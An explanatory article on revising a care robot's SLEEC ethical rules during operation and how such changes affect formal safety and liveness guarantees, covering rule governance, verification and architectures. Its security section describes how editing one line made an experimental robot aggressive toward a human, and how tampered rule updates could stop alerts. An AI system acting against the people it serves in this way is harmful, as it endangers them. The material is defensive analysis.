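# Changing a Robot's Ethical Rules While It Operates: Adaptation to Context and the Effect on Safety Guarantees

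## What a robot's ethical rules are and what a safety guarantee covers

Some robots that work among people have explicit ethical rules in addition to the software for their ordinary tasks. Each rule specifies what the robot should do in a particular circumstance. For example, a rule might cover when to wake a patient or whether to hand over medical data. Researchers call these SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A robot's rule set is all the rules in force at a given moment.

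When a robot's ethical rules are written down, engineers can translate them into logic and prove things about a robot that follows them. They can also swap the rules, even while the robot is working, when a patient with other wishes arrives or the law changes. However, a proof about the old rules does not cover the new ones. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for writing, checking and verifying SLEEC rules before a robot enters service. It lists among the open challenges how a robot could take on new norms in the field and keep the formal guarantees that engineers had established beforehand. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) reports more generally that current methods for robot software struggle when requirements change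 at runtime and the system has to stay consistent and safe.

### A care robot and its mealtime rule

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, who must keep to a strict diet and a training programme. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends to the robot. The robot leads exercise sessions, counts repetitions through its camera, reminds patients of their meals and calls staff when something looks wrong. Nine SLEEC rules constrain how it does this. One applies at mealtime, for instance between 12:30 and 1 pm. In plain words, the rule is as follows.

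| Situation at mealtime | What the robot must do | Principles behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is not ready to eat | Remind them to eat | Beneficence |
| ... unless they are asleep | Wake them gently within 5 minutes, or else alert the nurse | Beneficence, at some cost to dignity |
| ... unless they are in REM sleep | Do not wake them, and inform the nurse | Dignity and non-maleficence, at some cost to beneficence |
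| ... unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia | Alert the nurse | Non-maleficence |

Beneficence means doing good for the patient, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm. REM sleep is the sleep stage in which most vivid dreams occur, and hypoglycaemia is dangerously low blood sugar.

The condition in the first row, a patient who is not ready, is the rule's trigger. Until it holds, the robot doesn't have to do anything under this rule. Reminding the patient is the obligation, and an obligation can carry a time limit and a fallback, here five minutes and a call to the nurse. Each "unless" is an exception clause, also called a hedge clause or defeater in the literature, which replaces the obligation before it with a different one. Later clauses take priority over earlier ones. Mealtime is the rule's scope, the setting in which it applies. Outside mealtime, this rule doesn't require the robot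 to wake the same patient. If a patient asks for food then, another rule applies. The robot explains why they cannot eat yet, unless their glucose is low, in which case it brings an approved snack and informs the nurse.

Designers develop a rule like this in stages. They begin with broad principles and choose a proxy for each, meaning something concrete that a robot can detect or do. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues describe, a user's assent can be a proxy for autonomy, and voice recognition is the capability that lets the robot detect it. The designers use the proxies and capabilities to write a plain default rule. Lawyers, carers, ethicists and users then look for cases in which obeying the rule would damage another principle, and each case can become an exception clause. The standard example is a robot that helps people dress. If the user asks for the curtains to be open, the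 robot opens them to respect the user's autonomy. Opening them would take away an undressed user's privacy, so in that case an exception clause has the robot leave them closed and explain why. A further clause has it open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. The process stops when nobody raises a new concern, although there may still be concerns that nobody has identified.

De Sanctis and colleagues drafted the rehabilitation robot's rules themselves and refined them in interviews with four academics. All four had published on SLEEC rules and worked in computer science or a closely related field. A diabetes nurse might write the mealtime rule differently, which is one reason to expect that someone will want to change it.

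To act on the rule, the robot has to notice that it applies. The usual design is a control loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge). In the monitoring phase, the robot turns sensor data into conditions that the rules mention, such as "asleep". It then analyses which triggers and exceptions currently hold, plans a response, such as a gentle waking with a five-minute limit, and executes it through speech and movement. All four phases share a knowledge base that includes the rules. In the rehabilitation robot, a separate component called the enforcer runs this loop around the robot's own software and overrides its planned tasks when an obligation comes due. Sartaj and colleagues describe a newer variant, MAPLE-K, which adds a phase between planning and execution to check whether the plan is safe.

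### Context, preferences and rules

Suppose a patient was awake at noon yesterday and the robot gave them a mealtime reminder, but today they are asleep at noon and the robot wakes them. This is a context change. The robot acts differently under the same rule set because the mealtime rule already covered both cases. Anything engineers proved about the whole rule therefore holds on both days.

People's preferences can also change while the rules stay the same. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, built a simulated guide robot that separately stores each user's ethical profile, the user's present condition, and the surrounding context. In the profile, the user rates groups of people from 1 to 5 by how much the robot should favour them. In their example, the robot is serving Alice, who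 has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, an elderly man, asks for the pharmacy. Bob's profile gives 5 to people with small children, 3 to people in a hurry and 4 to the elderly. By his own ratings, Alice's claim outweighs his by 8 to 4, and the robot continues helping her. If he had given the elderly a 5 and the other two groups a 1, the two users' profiles would have disagreed, and the robot would have used a built-in default such as first come, first served. The procedure and the legal limits would have been the same in either case.

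A threshold works in much the same way. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, ask what "dressed" means in the curtain rule. In their example, a user scores each garment by how dressed it makes her feel: 0.4 for a T-shirt, 0.5 for trousers, 0.8 for a nightgown and 1 for a dress. She sets the threshold at 0.8, so a nightgown alone counts as dressed, and so do a T-shirt and trousers together. If she raised the threshold to 0.85, the robot would refuse to open the curtains when she wore only a nightgown, even though the wording of the rule had not changed.

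Where engineers store such a number affects what changing it involves. Assadi and Inverardi treat it as user input. In the rehabilitation robot, a room counts as too warm from 26 °C, and De Sanctis and colleagues wrote that figure into the same formal model as the rules, so lowering it to 24 °C means loading a new model. An earlier proof still holds if it works for any threshold temperature, but someone has to recheck it if any step relied on the figure of 26.

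A rule change adds, removes, edits or reorders rules or exception clauses. For example, if the centre's physicians decide that no patient should sleep through lunch and remove the REM clause, the robot then acts differently toward the same sleeping patient, even with the same glucose reading and recorded wishes.

Whether something is a preference or a rule is partly the designer's choice. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot settle people's ethical preferences at design time. They want systems to treat preferences as requirements and revise them while running, within fixed legal and safety limits. De Sanctis and colleagues would also let an individual's values lead to new rules. A patient's wish to be left alone at lunch could therefore enter the robot as a setting that an existing clause reads, or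 as a new clause that an expert writes for that case. The robot might behave the same way at the bedside, but the choice affects the proofs, because engineers can examine both values of an on/off setting in advance but cannot examine a clause that nobody has written yet.

### What a proof is a proof of

The idea of adding a separate ethical check to a robot predates SLEEC rules. In the 2000s and early 2010s, Ronald Arkin developed the ethical governor, which checked an autonomous system's plan before execution and blocked it if it broke a prescribed constraint. Alan Winfield's group followed in 2014 with the consequence engine, which simulated every action available to a small robot and scored the outcome for each party: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision, and 10 for a fall into a hole. If a person was heading for the hole, the robot could choose to get in their way, accepting a collision to prevent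 a fall.

Winfield's group had tested the engine by experiment. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove that it worked. They rewrote it as a program and put a robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They then ran a model checker, a tool that checks every possible execution of a program. They proved that the robot always reached its target, but could not prove that the humans never fell in, because in some executions the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. A further calculation showed that one human never fell in and the other did about 72% of the time. In the earlier trials with physical robots, the rescuer had saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues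 attributed the difference mainly to the grid being a cruder environment, where the robot could reach any square in a single step. They did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that this human had fallen in.

A safety guarantee is a claim about a rule set R, a model M of the robot, assumptions E about its surroundings and a property φ. The claim is that φ holds in every behaviour M can produce when it follows R in surroundings that satisfy E. Changing R, M or E makes it a different claim, which needs its own argument.

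The grid shows how much a guarantee depends on E. An example for M comes from Calinescu and colleagues, whose home-care robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, if the person assents. In one design they consider, the robot finishes its current task first. The verification tool returned a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the call came after five minutes, so the design violated a sound rule. A model can also include features that the machine lacks. The rehabilitation robot's mealtime rule has a five-minute limit in the formal model, but the prototype that De Sanctis and colleagues built on a real humanoid does not yet implement time limits, so a proof that relied on the limit would not cover that prototype.

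For φ, verification engineers distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, as in "the humans never fall into the hole". A liveness property states that something required eventually happens, as in "the robot reaches its target". "Safety" is narrower here than in everyday speech, because many liveness properties also matter a great deal to people's safety. "The nurse eventually hears" is a liveness property, but "the nurse hears within five minutes" is formally a safety property, because if five minutes pass without the nurse hearing, no later event can correct the failure.

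Take one of each for the care robot:

- **Safety:** the robot never wakes a patient who is in REM sleep.
- **Liveness:** whenever a patient is not ready at mealtime, the robot eventually reminds them, wakes them or gets word to a nurse.

Both properties can be proved for the current mealtime rule under some reasonable assumptions. The proof of the first assumes that the robot has correct information about whether the patient is asleep at the moment it acts, and that nothing else in its software can make it wake people. The proof of the second assumes that the robot completes what it starts and that its messages reach the nurse.

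If the physicians delete the REM clause, the robot will wake patients in REM sleep, so the safety property no longer holds. The liveness property still holds, because every remaining branch of the rule has the robot remind the patient, wake them or call the nurse. Suppose the physicians instead keep the REM clause and add a new one at the end, "unless the patient has asked for quiet, in which case do nothing". The robot's exercise rules already contain a similar clause for patients who prefer to train in silence. The safety property still holds, because the new clause never makes the robot wake anyone. But the liveness property fails, because a patient who once asked for quiet could be in REM sleep and at risk of hypoglycaemia for the whole of lunch without the robot alerting a nurse.

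Both original proofs were correct. Each covered every behaviour the old rules permitted, but the new rules permit some that the old ones did not. A rule change can look reasonable and still break a guarantee. For example, the home-care robot of Calinescu and colleagues has a sensible-looking mealtime rule: tell the user within ten minutes that it is time to eat, unless they are occupied, in which case remind them later. The wording does not oblige the robot ever to give that later reminder. If the rehabilitation centre replaced its own rule with this one, it would need a further rule to make the liveness property true again.

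## Deciding which rules may change and who may change them

The rehabilitation centre can reduce the risk that a rule change breaks a guarantee by limiting which changes are possible. Before anyone builds a robot with replaceable rules, its owners have to sort those rules into three groups: fixed rules, which nobody may change while the robot is in service; rules that a group of experts may revise; and rules that patients may adjust.

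Later exception clauses take priority, so a clause can be overridden even when its text is locked. For example, a patient who could add the request for quiet to the end of the mealtime rule would cancel the hypoglycaemia alert without editing it. A locked clause therefore has to come last in its rule.

### Hard and soft ethics

The usual basis for sorting the rules is a distinction from the philosophy of information. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) distinguishes hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is moral argument that helps to make or change the law. It can recommend breaking a law, and Floridi's example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond existing regulation, and it only recommends actions that are feasible, legal and compatible with human rights.

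Roboticists use "hard ethics" differently. Autili and colleagues use it to mean the constraints that law, regulation and safety requirements impose on a system. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) likewise refers to hard-ethics rules defined by legislation, and treats soft ethics as users' personal preferences. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) assumes compliance and models only soft ethics, as dispositions that can vary with the situation. On this usage, only the soft-ethics rules can change.

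This version is easier to program, but it leaves out part of Floridi's idea. His soft ethics includes choices made by companies and governments as well as individual preferences. The mealtime rule's REM clause is one such choice, a judgement that the centre makes for all its patients and that could reasonably change while the law stays the same. A robot therefore needs a middle group of rules for experts to revise. Floridi also treats human rights as a separate limit, and thinks it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments disregard those rights. A robot whose fixed rules only copied local law would lack that limit.

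Floridi warns that hard and soft ethics are often inseparable in practice, and one of the care robot's rules is a good example. The robot shares a patient's training or medical data on request, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised, in which case it refuses and explains why. De Sanctis and colleagues first linked this exception to the patient's autonomy. They then adopted the view of one of their four experts, who argued that it reflected a legal requirement instead, although two others thought it did protect autonomy.

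Once rules can change, the clause's label affects what the patient may change. If the clause only protects autonomy, a patient could switch it off and let the robot answer whatever her brother asks. If it is a legal requirement, the robot has to keep checking who is authorised, and the patient can only give or withdraw her own consent.

Cases that set privacy against the risk of harm are harder. Suppose a patient has refused to share her glucose readings, and at lunch her glucose falls dangerously low. The data rule covers only requests from other people, so the mealtime rule applies and the robot alerts the nurse. But a useful alert may reveal something about her glucose. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their rule language, which ranks people and then outcomes, would be too simple for home robots that must weigh privacy against reporting. The law does not always settle the matter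 either. Floridi notes that the 99 articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation leave grey areas even on topics they cover. The regulation's 173 non-binding recitals help to interpret the articles, and he says soft ethics helps to interpret both. Even a rule that copies the law can therefore depend on an ethical judgement.

One solution is to fix the duty to call for help but let the wording of the message follow the patient's wishes. For example, "Please come to room 4 now" calls the nurse without disclosing a reading. The robot's rules for starting an exercise session already work in a similar way, since they let the patient decide whether the door stays open but not whether to exercise in dangerous heat. If a patient likes the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks whether it may keep the door open. If she says no, the robot closes the door, alerts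 the nurse and doesn't start the session.

### Freezing, revising or negotiating the rules

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) discusses whether an eldercare robot should have pre-programmed ethics or let the people around it guide its reasoning. For example, the robot may have to decide whether to stop someone who wants to walk around the house despite some risk of falling. There are three main policies on who should answer such questions, and when.

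The most cautious policy is to approve the rules before deployment and then freeze them, so that the robot follows the rules engineers verified for as long as it is in service. It can still adapt to context through its exception clauses and settings. Freezing also gives developers time to find mistakes that are hard to spot in the written rules.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe such a mistake in a smart home that they helped to develop. The home could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or neither. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires the good to outweigh the bad and forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights consume resources, and "people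 are safe" a value of 10. They expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate people during a fire at night.

Instead, the program classed this plan as impermissible. People could leave only if they could see, so the lights, which had a small negative value, were the means of reaching safety. The principle forbids using something with negative value as a means, however large the benefit. Each line of the model looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. They conclude that stakeholders' approval does not make a rule set correct, and that developers should also verify specific properties, such as that the home evacuates people in every fire, day or night. The original developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer one of the causes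 of reaching safety.

A rule change needed within hours would leave little time for such analysis. But the same example also shows the main weakness of freezing the rules. If approval doesn't guarantee that rules are correct, some mistakes will only be discovered while the robot is in use, and a robot with frozen rules will repeat those mistakes until someone withdraws it.

Under the second policy, experts revise the rules and upload them to the running robot. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their system for this. Specialists in SLEEC rules write and refine the rules, and a compiler turns them into a formal model for analysis. An administrator sets the configuration and inspects the logs. The system can load a new model while the robot operates, without changing the robot's own software.

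The best argument for this policy is that people with relevant knowledge can correct a bad rule quickly, without leaving patients with no robot in the meantime. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed experts while drafting the rules, and the experts caught problems in them. Comments from two experts led to replacing the last clause of the rule for starting a session, which dealt with physical discomfort, with the question about the open door. An expert also suggested the rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. But expert revisions can introduce errors too. When one expert proposed splitting the session rule into complementary rules, another had to adjust the result to avoid inconsistencies. The paper does not specify who must approve an upload or how the server checks who sent it.

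Under the third policy, the robot negotiates with the people around it. Autili and colleagues argue for this with the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are fixed, but within them the drone has to balance the quality of its data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby. People may accept less intrusion near homes than in a nature reserve, and the disturbance that wildlife can tolerate may depend on the season. Operators, residents and conservation agencies may want different things, so the drone would look for a compromise during operation.

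Autili and colleagues want designers to write ethical meta-requirements, which prescribe how a system acquires, represents, updates and enforces people's ethical preferences. An ordinary requirement for a care robot might be "remind the patient at 12:30". A meta-requirement would specify how the robot finds out when the patient wants a reminder, what it does if her roommate objects, and which limits no agreement may override. Designers would leave what Autili and colleagues call "empty slots" in the architecture, and the robot would fill them while it operates.

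The strongest argument for negotiation is that patients know things about their own values that no panel of experts can know in advance. Those values may also change during a stay. Negotiation could also be compatible with strong guarantees. If the meta-requirements confine every outcome to a range known in advance, engineers can try to prove before deployment that a property holds across the whole range. If they succeed, no later agreement within that range could break the property.

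However, the paper is a research agenda. Autili and colleagues have not built such a system, and they leave its design, simulations and user studies to future work. They point out that existing automated negotiation mostly concerns prices and resources, whereas people may have no common scale for comparing privacy with harm to wildlife. Reichert and colleagues' guide robot avoided this problem by using numerical ratings, but it handled only a narrow kind of conflict. It is also unclear how to represent people who cannot take part, such as a patient who is asleep or confused. Autili and colleagues also list as an open question how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it. For instance, a persistent relative might persuade the robot to stop waking a patient for meals.

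Giving users more choice also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of systems that learn ethical behaviour from rewards, found that most of the algorithms it covered came without any statement of who decides what is right. The review suggests that letting users specify the ethics shifts responsibility from the developer to the user, and that this much customisation could make a system troublesome to use. Dennis and Fisher instead place responsibility on the developer or deployer, because these systems are not full moral agents. Their position is the better starting point for a care robot, because a patient who chooses a setting on the day she is admitted can't foresee how it will affect her during a medical emergency. The developer and the centre should therefore ensure that every setting she can choose is safe.

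### The security cost of replaceable rules

If the centre can change a robot's rules remotely, an intruder or a dishonest employee may be able to change them too. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small a harmful change can be. They put two 60 cm tall humanoid robots in a small arena with two marked positions that served as buttons, one of which was correct in each trial. One robot played a human who walked towards a button without knowing whether it was the right one. The other played an assistant that knew which button was correct.

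About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer evaluated five actions: going to the left button, going to the right button, pointing left, pointing right, and doing nothing. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the "human" would follow any pointing. It then scored each robot's final position with the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the distance from the wrong button. If d is in metres, a robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code combined the two scores into an overall value for the action. The layer enforced the action with the highest value if the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

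Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line, and obtained three different robots.

| What the line counted | Resulting robot | If the "human" headed for the wrong button | If the "human" headed for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's score | Helpful | Pointed to the correct button | Did not interfere |
| The robot's own score | Competitive | Went to the correct button itself | Went to the correct button itself |
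| The human's score with a minus sign | Aggressive | Did nothing | Pointed to the wrong button |

The assistant needed the same ability to predict a person's behaviour in all three cases. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the problem to grow as ethical robots get better at understanding people's preferences, emotions and weaknesses, because that knowledge would also help a robot do harm. Their experiment was small, with a few repetitions of each condition, and it used a robot in place of the human. They also had full access to the code, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could make the same edit.

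Explicit rules have a similar weakness. Replacing "alert the nurse" with "do nothing" in the final clause of the mealtime rule would stop the robot from calling for help when the patient is in most danger. Freezing the rules only partly protects against this. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the code that evaluated outcomes. An attacker could reach such code through ordinary software updates, even if the robot had no way to receive new ethical rules.

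Recent surveys suggest that commercial robots differ widely in how well their makers protect them. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, list over-the-air updates among the features that expose humanoid robots to attack. They assessed three commercial humanoids against 39 known attacks and 35 defences, and the risk-weighted scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. They knew of no major public attack on a humanoid at the time. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, compared six commercial four-legged robots using public documents and disclosed flaws. One manufacturer gives each robot its own cryptographic key, while another's products had credential weaknesses that affected whole fleets. Some robots also connected to the manufacturer's servers without their operators' knowledge. These robots mostly do inspection, military or rescue work, and public documents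 may not show every safeguard. Still, a centre should not assume that a robot's update channel is secure just because the robot is on sale.

One defence is to authenticate updates. The people who approve a rule set attach a digital signature to it, and the robot rejects any rule set without a valid one. The signature should also cover a version number, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old rule set with a known fault. Vanderelst and Winfield considered a related scheme in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They thought it feasible but unlikely to deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and called for regulation and legislation.

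Signatures do not protect against designers, because a manufacturer that holds the signing key can sign harmful rules. They are more useful against outsiders, who would have to steal a key or find a way around the check. Sabouri rates protections for robots' communication links as ready for field use, but defences for perception and the operator's interface as largely experimental. However, disabling a care robot when a check fails would create a new danger. If a network outage at noon made the check fail, nobody would get a reminder and the robot would not call the nurse. It would be safer for the robot to check each rule set once, when it arrives, and to keep using the last approved set if the new one fails.

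The centre can also separate roles so that nobody can both write a rule and install it. The design by De Sanctis and colleagues distinguishes the experts from the administrator, and the robot could require a signature from each. Someone who stole a single password could not then change the mealtime rule. If both the experts and the administrator signed a bad rule set, a safety layer that engineers verify independently of the ethical rules would limit the physical harm.

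Logs help people find and reverse a bad change, though they don't prevent it. Autili and colleagues want systems to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each ethical adaptation. If a robot's rules can be replaced, the log also needs to record which version was in force at each action. If the robot wakes a patient from REM sleep, staff can then tell whether it misread the sleep data or was following a version without the REM clause. Whoever uploads rules should not be able to edit these records.

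### A division for the care robot

The rehabilitation centre could divide authority over its robot's rules as follows. The times are rough and depend mainly on how much checking each change needs.

| Type of rule | Example | Who may change it | Approval | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed legal and safety rules | Alert the nurse if a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia | Nobody during operation; the manufacturer and the centre in a new release | Legal, clinical and safety review, with new proofs | Weeks or months, with the robot out of service |
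| Permissions to change rules | Physicians may edit the REM clause | Nobody during operation; the centre's management in a new release | The same review as for fixed rules | Weeks or months |
| Clinical and institutional rules | Do not wake a patient in REM sleep | Physicians, with specialists in SLEEC rules | Signatures from a second clinician and from an engineer who has rechecked the guarantees | Days, with installation between meals |
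| Time limits and thresholds | Minutes allowed for waking a patient before the robot calls the nurse | The nurse in charge, within a range that engineers have already verified | None in advance; the robot logs the change | Minutes |
| Personal preferences and consent | Silence during exercise; permission to share data | The patient or their legal representative | The patient or representative confirms the choice | At once |
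| Preferences that conflict between patients | Reminder times for two patients who share a room | The nurse in charge, until negotiation by robots is proven | Agreement of the patients affected, within the fixed rules | Minutes |
| Return to an earlier approved rule set | Undoing a faulty edit to the REM clause | The nurse in charge or the administrator | None in advance if the earlier set is still lawful; clinicians review it afterwards | Minutes |

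## Building a robot whose behaviour follows context and whose rules can be replaced

Dividing authority like this only helps if people can change one rule without editing the rest of the robot's software. If a programmer has spread the mealtime rule across the code for speech, movement and messages, they have to edit all of that code to remove the REM clause, and the physicians won't get their change within days. Researchers have proposed three designs that keep the rules more separate: guard formulas, which adjust the values a robot reasons with; code layers, which turn each exception clause into an alternative version of a task; and an enforcer, a separate program that holds the rules and supervises the robot.

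### Guard formulas

A value that suits one situation may be wrong in another. Most people want to be able to see in the evening but not while they are asleep, so a smart home that weighs visibility against electricity use needs to give visibility a different weight in each case. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, proposed storing each such difference as an update with a condition attached. They call the values or rules that a system reasons with its "ethical encoding". A context specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where the guard formula φ is a logical statement that is true in the context, such as "it is night", and f is a function that turns the ethical encoding into the version for that context.

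Their simplest example is a home that checks its lights every ten minutes and switches one off if the result has a utility above zero. Having the lights off is worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, and 0 at night. In the evening, switching off a light scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the home leaves it on. At night the same action scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the home switches it off. It also switches lights off during the day, because people can see by daylight and the −10 doesn't apply.

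Dennis and colleagues built JUNO, a system that works this way. In each cycle, JUNO collects facts from its surroundings and infers others from them. It then returns to a default encoding and applies the update for every guard that is true. An ethical reasoner uses the result to determine which actions are permissible, and JUNO carries out one, or does nothing if there are none. Because JUNO returns to the default in every cycle, an adjustment disappears when its context ends, and nobody has to write a rule to undo it.

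Two guards, such as "evening" and "fire", can be true at once. Dennis and colleagues therefore require the updates of any two such guards to agree on every value they both set, so that the order of the updates makes no difference. They do not say what a system should do when contexts conflict.

The mealtime rule would have this problem, because a patient can be asleep and at risk of hypoglycaemia at the same time, and the two conditions call for different actions. In a SLEEC rule, the order of the clauses determines which action applies. With guards, the designers would have to write that priority into the formulas, as in "asleep, and not in REM sleep, and not at risk of hypoglycaemia". Adding a clause could then require editing the guards of several earlier ones.

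Guards have the advantage of working with more than one ethical theory. In a larger example, JUNO runs a home with children and a games console. A utilitarian version, which adds up the good and bad consequences, turns on the console whenever the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. A Kantian version rejects any action that uses a person purely as a means to someone else's end. It turns on the console only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television. Both versions use the same contexts and guards.

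### The smart home's utilities

The smart home that would not plan an evacuation in the dark also ran on JUNO. Dennis and Fisher used values of −1 for the lights and 10 for safety. With these values, the principle of double effect gives the following results for a fire at night.

| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility | Why the principle rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 0 | The total must be above zero |
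| Turn on the lights | No | −1 | The total must be above zero |
| Attempt an evacuation | No, because they cannot see | 0 | The total must be above zero |
| Do both | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 | The lights have a negative value and are the means to safety |

A utilitarian reasoner would choose the last option. The principle of double effect permits none of the four, and JUNO does nothing when no action is permissible, so everyone would stay in the burning house.

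The program decides whether something is a means by testing what would happen without it. Without the lights nobody reaches safety, so the program classes them as a means. The model also breaks another of the principle's conditions, that no intended consequence may have a negative value, because "lights on" has a negative value and the developers listed it as the intended consequence of switching on the lights.

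*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis, gives a fuller version of the example that also assigns −1 to people leaving the house. People escape a fire by leaving, so with these numbers the principle would forbid evacuation even in daylight. A guard can solve this. In the 2021 version of the home, leaving has a small negative value by default, but the guard for "fire" sets it to 0. The same guard could also set the value for the lights to 0. That would remove the objection to using them as a means, though the plan would still have to meet the principle's other conditions.

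However, guards can't make every repair. An update in JUNO can change utilities, goals, background facts and who benefits or suffers from an outcome, but not the causal links between events. Dennis and Fisher now favour a repair that treats resource use as a side effect. This adds a causal link, so someone would have to rewrite the underlying model.

Dennis and colleagues also used a model checker on the 2021 home. They treated each guard's truth value as an input, and the checker explored every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them. They proved that whenever the system believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. The proof covers the utilitarian and Kantian versions but not the double effect version, which caused the trouble. It also doesn't show that the home will detect a fire or that people will get out.

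The checker explored every change of context, so the proof covers them all, but only for the context specifications that existed at the time. Dennis and colleagues expected users to revise these specifications, for example when parents change their minds about screen time, and the checker would then have to run again. If a revision broke the evacuation property, the checker would return a specific situation where the home fails to evacuate, which would help the user find the mistake.

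### Code layers

Guards work well for a system that calculates with values, but SLEEC rules prescribe actions. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes CO-SLEEC, a design that builds each action into the robot's code. It uses context-oriented programming, in which a programmer writes several versions of the same method (a named piece of code that does one job). Each alternative version belongs to a layer. When the program activates a layer, calling the method runs that layer's version instead of the ordinary one.

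A SLEEC rule fits this pattern closely. For the mealtime rule, a developer would write one method for dealing with a patient who is not ready, and the rule's trigger would be the event that calls it. The ordinary version reminds the patient to eat, and each exception clause becomes a layer with its own version of the method. In the REM layer, for example, the method lets the patient sleep and informs the nurse.

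Casadei and colleagues implemented the design in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which a robot's software is split into programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. A node called the Context Listener watches for changes such as a patient falling asleep and starts an evaluation of the relevant rules. The Layer Manager then activates at most one layer for each rule. The robot's tasks are also nodes, and each task that a rule constrains includes every version of its method. When the trigger occurs, the task runs the active layer's version.

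The robot has therefore selected the right behaviour before it needs it. If the patient enters REM sleep at 12:20, the manager can activate the REM layer then, and the mealtime task runs the corresponding version at 12:30. The developer can also fit each version to its task. To wake the patient gently, the robot might dim its screen, approach slowly and speak quietly, and the code for all of this is in one place.

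The drawback is that a new clause usually needs a programmer. If the physicians want the robot to play music before it wakes anyone, a specialist in SLEEC rules can write the clause, but a developer has to write the new version of the method and install it in the mealtime task. Tasks for other rules that have the robot wake patients may need the same change. Casadei and colleagues do not describe a way to install a new layer while the robot is working. Their three-page abstract also reports no evaluation, so there is no evidence yet on how quickly or reliably the layers switch.

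### A separate enforcer with a replaceable model

SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built for the rehabilitation robot, keeps the rules in a file that a separate server executes, not in the robot's own code. The file describes an Abstract State Machine, a formal model with a state and a list of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, make this update". At each step, all the instructions whose conditions hold make their updates simultaneously. The model is precise enough for engineers to analyse mathematically, and a computer can run it directly, so the centre can use the same file for analysis and operation without translating the rules a second time.

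Suppose a patient is in REM sleep when lunch begins, and her glucose is normal. The system works as follows:

1. The monitor reads data from the smartwatch and converts it into conditions that the rules mention, such as "asleep" and "in REM sleep".
2. When a condition changes, the monitor notifies the enforcer, which asks the server to execute one step of the model.
3. The server clears the obligations from the previous step and evaluates all the rules in parallel. It returns the new obligations, which are to let the patient sleep and to inform the nurse.
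4. The executor translates these into tasks that the robot can perform, such as sending a message.
5. The robot's own behaviour manager carries out the tasks ahead of anything else it had planned, once the robot is in a state where it can safely change course.

To change the rules, a configuration program sends a newly compiled model file to the server's upload endpoint. The enforcer only requests the next step, so it doesn't need to change when the rules do. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for a firefighting drone, in which experts upload each refined model to the running system, but it reports no measurements.

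Uploading new rules is enough only if they use conditions and actions that the robot already has. The monitor contains the code that turns sensor data into conditions, and the executor contains the code that turns obligations into tasks. Deleting the REM clause requires only a new file. But if the physicians want a clause for patients with a visitor, and the robot can't yet recognise visitors, a developer has to extend the monitor first.

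### Regions of ethical states

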